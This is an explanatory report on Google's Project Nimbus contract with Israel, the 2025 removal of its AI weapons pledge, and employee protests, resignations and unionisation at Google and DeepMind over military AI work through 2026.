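The Intercept later published more of the risk assessment, which dates from early 2021. Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. It was also "not permitted to restrict the types of services and information" that the government moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies and the state. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally.

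This is the best evidence for Koren's claim that Google broke its principles. Google had identified a material risk of harm, which obliged it to add appropriate safety constraints. Its consultant proposed an obvious one, but Google apparently did not adopt it, since its 2022 training materials offered Nimbus users the full range of its cloud AI. Google did limit Cloud Vision to face detection, and it may have obtained unpublished assurances from Israel. The principles also let Google decide which constraints were appropriate. Koren's claim is therefore plausible but not proven.

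### The terms of the contract

Google has said repeatedly that its terms of service apply to Nimbus. An Israeli government overview of the contract contradicts this, stating that "adjusted" terms are "the only terms that shall apply" to the cloud services and that the government may use anything in the suppliers' catalogues. Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. According to one of Google's internal reports, if Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the interpretation that most favours the customer applies.

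In October 2025 +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, whereas the risk assessment had described the deal before Google signed it. According to the report, which The Wire republished, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even if Israel breaches their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. Israel may not use the services to break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology, but it may otherwise use them as it likes. The drafters had worried that the companies might cut off a customer under pressure from employees or shareholders.

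If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the contract also requires the company to send Israel a coded payment based on the telephone code of the court's country. For an order from Italy, whose code is 39, the company would pay 3,900 shekels. Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

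Google would also find it hard to leave the contract. The second internal report says that Israel can extend it to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked in 2021 whether Google could ever end the service, a lawyer for the Finance Ministry replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

Microsoft's case shows what difference these terms make. In September 2025, it blocked Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, from a cloud service (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). It acted after the press reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could block the unit because it had separate contracts with Israel. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to Nimbus partly because they were willing to give up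 that power.

### How the Israeli military uses Nimbus

The Defence Ministry and the army are Nimbus customers. Two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, must also buy any cloud services from Google or Amazon unless they obtain an exemption, according to the procurement document that The Intercept reported on in 2024. The document does not specify what they buy or from which company. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon's cloud.

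Israeli security sources told +972 Magazine and its partners that the army had made extensive use of the Nimbus data centres. The commander of the army's computing unit said that the companies' cloud and AI services had given it "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. These statements suggest that the military use of Nimbus was more than incidental. But they do not show how much of that use involved Google rather than Amazon, and some of the most specific evidence concerns Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF, for instance, cites a report that the military stored the results of mass surveillance of Palestinians on Amazon's cloud. In 2026 EFF acknowledged that "conclusive public evidence has not yet emerged for all the companies", but argued that companies should act on a credible risk without waiting for proof.

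A whistleblower who used to work at Google has since described a case that involved the company more directly. In July 2024, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google's cloud division to help make Gemini, its AI model, better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Staff made suggestions and ran tests. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the whistleblower says is an army contractor, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). The whistleblower complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Google had broken its AI Principles and so misled investors.

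Google denied this, saying it had given standard help-desk advice to an account that spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for "any meaningful usage". That defence is weaker than it sounds, because Google charges 15 cents a minute, after a free allowance, to track objects in video with a related service, so $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage. The principles also set no minimum spend. However, the customer reported that the fault had resolved itself, and the complaint contains no specific evidence that the work was connected with Gaza.

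The task, recognising objects in aerial footage, closely resembled Project Maven. In 2024, an apparent military user could get help with it by filing a support request. NZ Herald reported that when Google published the AI Principles in 2018, the company said it would not have bid for Maven had the principles already existed.

### What the principles did stop

The principles had some effect. Google cited them when it withdrew from the Pentagon's JEDI contract in 2018. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that in 2020 Google's cloud division considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It turned the work down after weeks of discussion because reviewers feared that the system would perpetuate racial and gender bias. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), another reprint of the article, reports that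 Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020.

The block on emotion analysis seems to have applied only to new features. The Nimbus training slides from 2022 still advertised Cloud Vision's ability to detect emotions. They demonstrated it on the giant grinning face at the entrance to a Sydney amusement park, which the software rated "very unlikely" to express any of the emotions on its list.

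Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, with particular attention to areas such as government work and surveillance. The number of reviews does not show how many projects Google refused. Even the whistleblower called the process "robust" in general, but alleged that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true".

Google made all of its known refusals before it had sold anything. The principles could influence which contracts it bid for and what it built to order. They had much less influence over how customers used general-purpose tools they had already bought, and almost none under the Nimbus terms. Some of the restraint may not have come from the principles. Nolan (2026) writes that the backlash over Maven left Google wary of American defence projects, and a company afraid of its staff might have turned down the same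 work without any written rules.

### The removal of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had included what critics call its weapons pledge, the promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that the new principles instead commit Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with the user's goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

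Parts of the old list survive in a looser form. Google still says it will weigh benefits against risks, and it still considers whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. International law was once the basis of a prohibition, but now Google's oversight is only meant to "align with" it. Google did not replace the entries on weapons and surveillance.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards since 2018. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead" and should work with companies to create AI that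 "supports national security".

The national security argument could justify building weapons for democratic governments, but Hassabis and Manyika did not make that case openly. Their post does not mention weapons or surveillance, or explain why a democracy would need surveillance that violates accepted norms. When AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

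A week later, Koren's old campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, responded in *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025). It called the restrictions "specific concessions made by the executives to worker outcry against Project Maven" and their removal a betrayal. It also blamed the change on Nimbus, saying it had warned for years that such contracts would shift Google's policies, and that the war in Gaza had given Google a demonstration to show other militaries. The campaign offered no internal evidence that Nimbus had led to the decision. The statement does not name Koren, who is linked to its argument through the campaign she helped to found.

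No Tech for Apartheid also described the old pledge in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It said Google's commitment to ethical work had always been "toothless PR", but also that executives had removed principles "that restricted them from building military and surveillance technology". If the pledge had restricted nothing, Google would have had little reason to remove it and endure a week of bad headlines.

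Google could have had other reasons to delete the pledge, even if it was ineffective. Critics could quote it, and the whistleblower used it as grounds for a securities complaint over work done in 2024. But the campaign suggested a better explanation when it asked whether Google now meant to move from selling militaries its standard technology to "openly making custom AI for militaries". The pledge had been an obstacle to such custom work, as Google conceded when it said it would not have bid for Maven. It had not been much of an obstacle to Nimbus, which Google signed and kept while the pledge was in force.

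The removal therefore supports Koren's complaint about Nimbus but counts against the broader claim that the principles never restrained anything. Google continued to cite the principles afterwards. In 2025 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how customers use its technology in conflict zones, citing the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary. Google (2026) still described its work as "guided by our AI Principles".

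In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that Gemini would be the first AI model on GenAI.mil, a platform for Defense Department staff. A broader agreement followed in 2026. The old principles would probably have allowed an office assistant for soldiers, so the December announcement alone is not evidence that Google needed to remove the pledge.

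## Can employee protest still stop a military contract?

Koren left Google believing that its employees could still get the company out of Project Nimbus. She cited the public statements Google and Amazon made in response to the September 2022 protests, while Schubiner cited Project Maven. Google gave up Maven and Dragonfly after its staff protested, but later campaigns against Nimbus, work with the border agencies and a new Pentagon agreement have not ended a contract. Some current and former employees think they have lost the leverage they had in 2018.

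### The sit-ins and the DeepMind letter

In April 2024, No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins and protests at Google offices, including in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle. Police arrested nine employees. Google kept the Nimbus contract and fired 28 workers, then about 20 more. According to Hendrix, the fired workers called the firings retaliation.

Google has not punished every protest so severely. Angela, an employee in its advertising business whom Hendrix interviewed in March 2026, had sat in company cafés behind signs inviting questions about Google's ties to immigration enforcement. She said her managers had not warned her about it. She also said that colleagues were afraid for their jobs, which would be understandable after about 50 firings.

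Nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that urged Google to end its contracts with military organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They appealed to Google's AI Principles, which still contained the weapons pledge. Google told TIME that it complied with the principles, and defended Nimbus much as it had against Koren's campaign.

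### The 2026 petition on immigration enforcement

Early in 2026, after federal agents had killed Keith Porter, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, 1,500 Google workers signed a petition about the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and CBP. Hendrix describes it as a demand to cut those contracts. Alex, an engineer he interviewed, listed four milder demands: that Google acknowledge the danger to its workers, answer their questions about government contracts, protect everyone from cafeteria staff to data-centre employees, and disclose its ties to the agencies and set limits on them.

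Alex said that executives had not responded. When employees raised the subject on internal forums, the last answer Alex had heard was that Google works with various agencies, including NASA on space exploration.

This campaign had a direct link to Koren's. Alex had joined No Tech for Apartheid in November 2025 after seeing its flyers about Nimbus, and Angela joined after signing the petition. Alex called Maven "the success story that we want to replicate".

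### The Pentagon agreement

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, a rival AI company, drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

While Google was negotiating its own agreement, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. They argued that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes them as saying that the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with harm was to "reject any classified workloads".

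The letter became public on 27 April. Within about a day, the press reported that Google had signed.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree in it that the AI is not for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Legal experts said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to include a guarantee against some domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, but he cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

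Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and that many colleagues still had not heard of the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, said the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

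### Four resignations

At least four employees resigned in 2026 over Google's military work, though their objections differed.

René Mayrhofer, a pacifist and senior engineer in Android security, objected to the "any lawful purpose" deals and Google's retreat from its climate goals in a farewell note in May, according to TechSpot. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) quotes the same note.

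Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, left on 9 June. He did not object to military work as such. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes a 25-page proposal he wrote for Google that would have permitted missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. It would have ruled out targeting without human control and the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred it to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

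Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left DeepMind in October, objected mainly to weak oversight. He told the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough to deploy AI safely "in military and classified settings", or to safely develop superintelligence later. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report, including Google's reply that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process.

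Liguori's objections were the closest to Koren's. She worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, and said it felt "hypocritical" to discuss such good causes without "even mentioning Project Nimbus" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She said when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide", someone deleted the links for breaking internal rules on aggressive language.

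The Pentagon agreement finally made her decide to leave. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working, then formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a wider objection from her farewell letter, in which she called the race to deploy AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea". Koren's campaign had not made that argument.

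Not all the objectors of 2026 were Koren's successors. Some employees of Google and OpenAI, for instance, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Alex told Hendrix that this was a separate movement from No Tech for Apartheid, though some people might belong to both.

### The case that employees still have leverage

Protest can work by making a company look unreliable to its military customers. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. The brief supporting Anthropic revived their fear that Google might back out again, according to a passage that Turner quotes. Turner believes his campaign may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation, although it did not prevent the agreement.

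In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. The withdrawal suggests that Google will sometimes give up a project plainly meant to produce a weapon, as Maven's critics had wanted, but it is not evidence that a protest stopped the work.

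A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) said that employees' leverage had never "been very direct" and lay in making controversial projects too damaging to continue. On this view, a campaign needs to threaten something executives value more than the contract, but it does not need a majority or even the support of the people who run the project.

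Turner reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary research engineers but not a handful of its best-known ones, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that crossed their red lines, and several senior employees signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

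Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic, but Google made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding limits. This inference is weak, because Google might have refused even Dean. Dean left later in 2026 to found a company, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. The strategy of relying on a few irreplaceable people therefore remains largely untested.

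### The case that the leverage has gone

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers. She said companies want to spend the money on AI instead and think it may even replace engineers. She added that tech workers had never organised particularly well because employers had usually treated them well enough that they had little need to.

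She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it "harder to organize internally". In 2022, Koren and Schubiner had also described growing secrecy. Employees could still find one another, but it took more work. In February 2026, Turner posted his objections in a DeepMind discussion channel, which colleagues elsewhere in the company would not have seen. One message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he then wrote privately to the people who had reacted and asked them to sign his petition.

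Resignations may also do less damage than they once did. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who joined for the lab's original mission could leave, but that "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers could replace them. Alex argued for staying because, if everyone who objected left, only the apathetic would remain, which he thought was just what Google's leaders wanted.

Google could also argue in 2026 that its rivals had accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A Pentagon official said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. With several suppliers, the Pentagon loses much less if one supplier's staff rebel.

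The punishment of Anthropic also made refusing riskier. Google's executives had to decide whether to risk the same treatment, whereas they had faced no comparable threat over Maven in 2018. A judge later called Anthropic's supply-chain label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

### Does withdrawal only move the work?

Even if a protest ends a company's military contract, the military may find another supplier. After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the US military, took over the work. Turner concedes that if Google had insisted on his limits in 2026, the Pentagon would have refused them and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would still have supplied its models. But he thinks Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier.

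If another company takes over the work, how much that matters depends on what the protesters want. The Maven signers wanted Google out of military work, and its departure met much of that demand, whoever did the work next. Koren's campaign also wanted to prevent the surveillance of Palestinians. Google's withdrawal from Nimbus would not be enough to do that, because Amazon supplies the same customers. The campaigners seem to have understood this, since they organised at both companies from the start.

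Others think Google should not withdraw at all. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. "So I think we need to work with governments," he said. Another argument is that voters can remove the politicians who direct an army but not Google's engineers, so it is not obvious that a thousand engineers should decide what the army may use.

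Turner replied that a company can help a democracy defend itself without accepting every use that its government calls lawful, and his proposal tried to do that. The accountability argument is also less persuasive than it first appears, because employees who refuse to build something are not taking control of the military. The government can still buy from someone else, as it did with Maven. Neither reply would satisfy a pacifist such as Mayrhofer, or those signers of the April letter who wanted no classified work.

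### Comparing the campaigns

| Contract or product | Staff who signed | Refusals to work | Google's way out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 | Nine engineers refused to build the air gap, which other military contracts needed | Let an 18-month contract expire | Not renewed |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 | No collective refusal known | Google's own product, with no customer to release it | Ended |
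| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Roughly 800 to 1,000, including Amazon staff | Sit-ins in 2024; no collective refusal by project staff known | Seven-year contract that Google has little power to leave | Continues |
| ICE and CBP, 2026 | 1,500 | No collective refusal known | Terms unpublished; some sales go through other firms | No known cancellation |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Turner and Liguori stopped work individually | Free to decline before signing; later exit terms unpublished | Signed |

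The number of signatures does not by itself explain the outcomes. Protests against Dragonfly and the immigration contracts drew similar numbers of signatures, but only Dragonfly ended, and Google's privacy team had also intervened in that case. The 2024 letter had support from as large a share of DeepMind's staff as the Maven petition had from Google's, but it did not achieve the same result.

The outcome of each protest seems to have depended more on how easily Google could leave the project. Google could end Maven by letting the contract expire and Dragonfly by reassigning its own engineers, but it cannot easily leave Nimbus. The Nimbus contract's drafters had employee pressure in mind, so the success of earlier protests may have made later contracts harder to break.

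But exit terms cannot explain why employees failed to stop the Pentagon agreement, because they wrote to Pichai while Google was still negotiating and had no contract to break. Several other things had changed since 2018, and it is unclear which of them made the difference. Workers were easier to replace, rivals had signed, the government had punished a company that refused, and Google had already removed its weapons pledge. Its executives may also have come to believe in military work.

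The comparison also cannot show whether refusing to work is more effective than signing a petition. Maven is the only campaign in the table with a documented group refusal, and the nine engineers involved were not refusing to work on Maven itself.

### The union drive at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London are trying to regain leverage through a union. In May 2026, 98 per cent of voting Communication Workers Union members at the lab backed a bid for recognition, though the lab's staff as a whole did not vote. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

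Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed to satisfy the organisers. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith.

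Employees did win a concession that month on their right to speak. Google's contracts had barred DeepMind staff in Britain for life from criticising the company, and dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google dropped the clause for new hires, and an executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. Liguori had already broken the clause. The change makes public criticism safer for former employees but gives them no say over contracts.

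*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 1 December 2026) said that about 1,200 employees would soon vote on the union, and that concern over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology had prompted much of the drive. Winning the vote would not automatically give them power over such work. Google described the request it rejected in May as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", so the union would still have to negotiate or strike for the right to refuse military projects.
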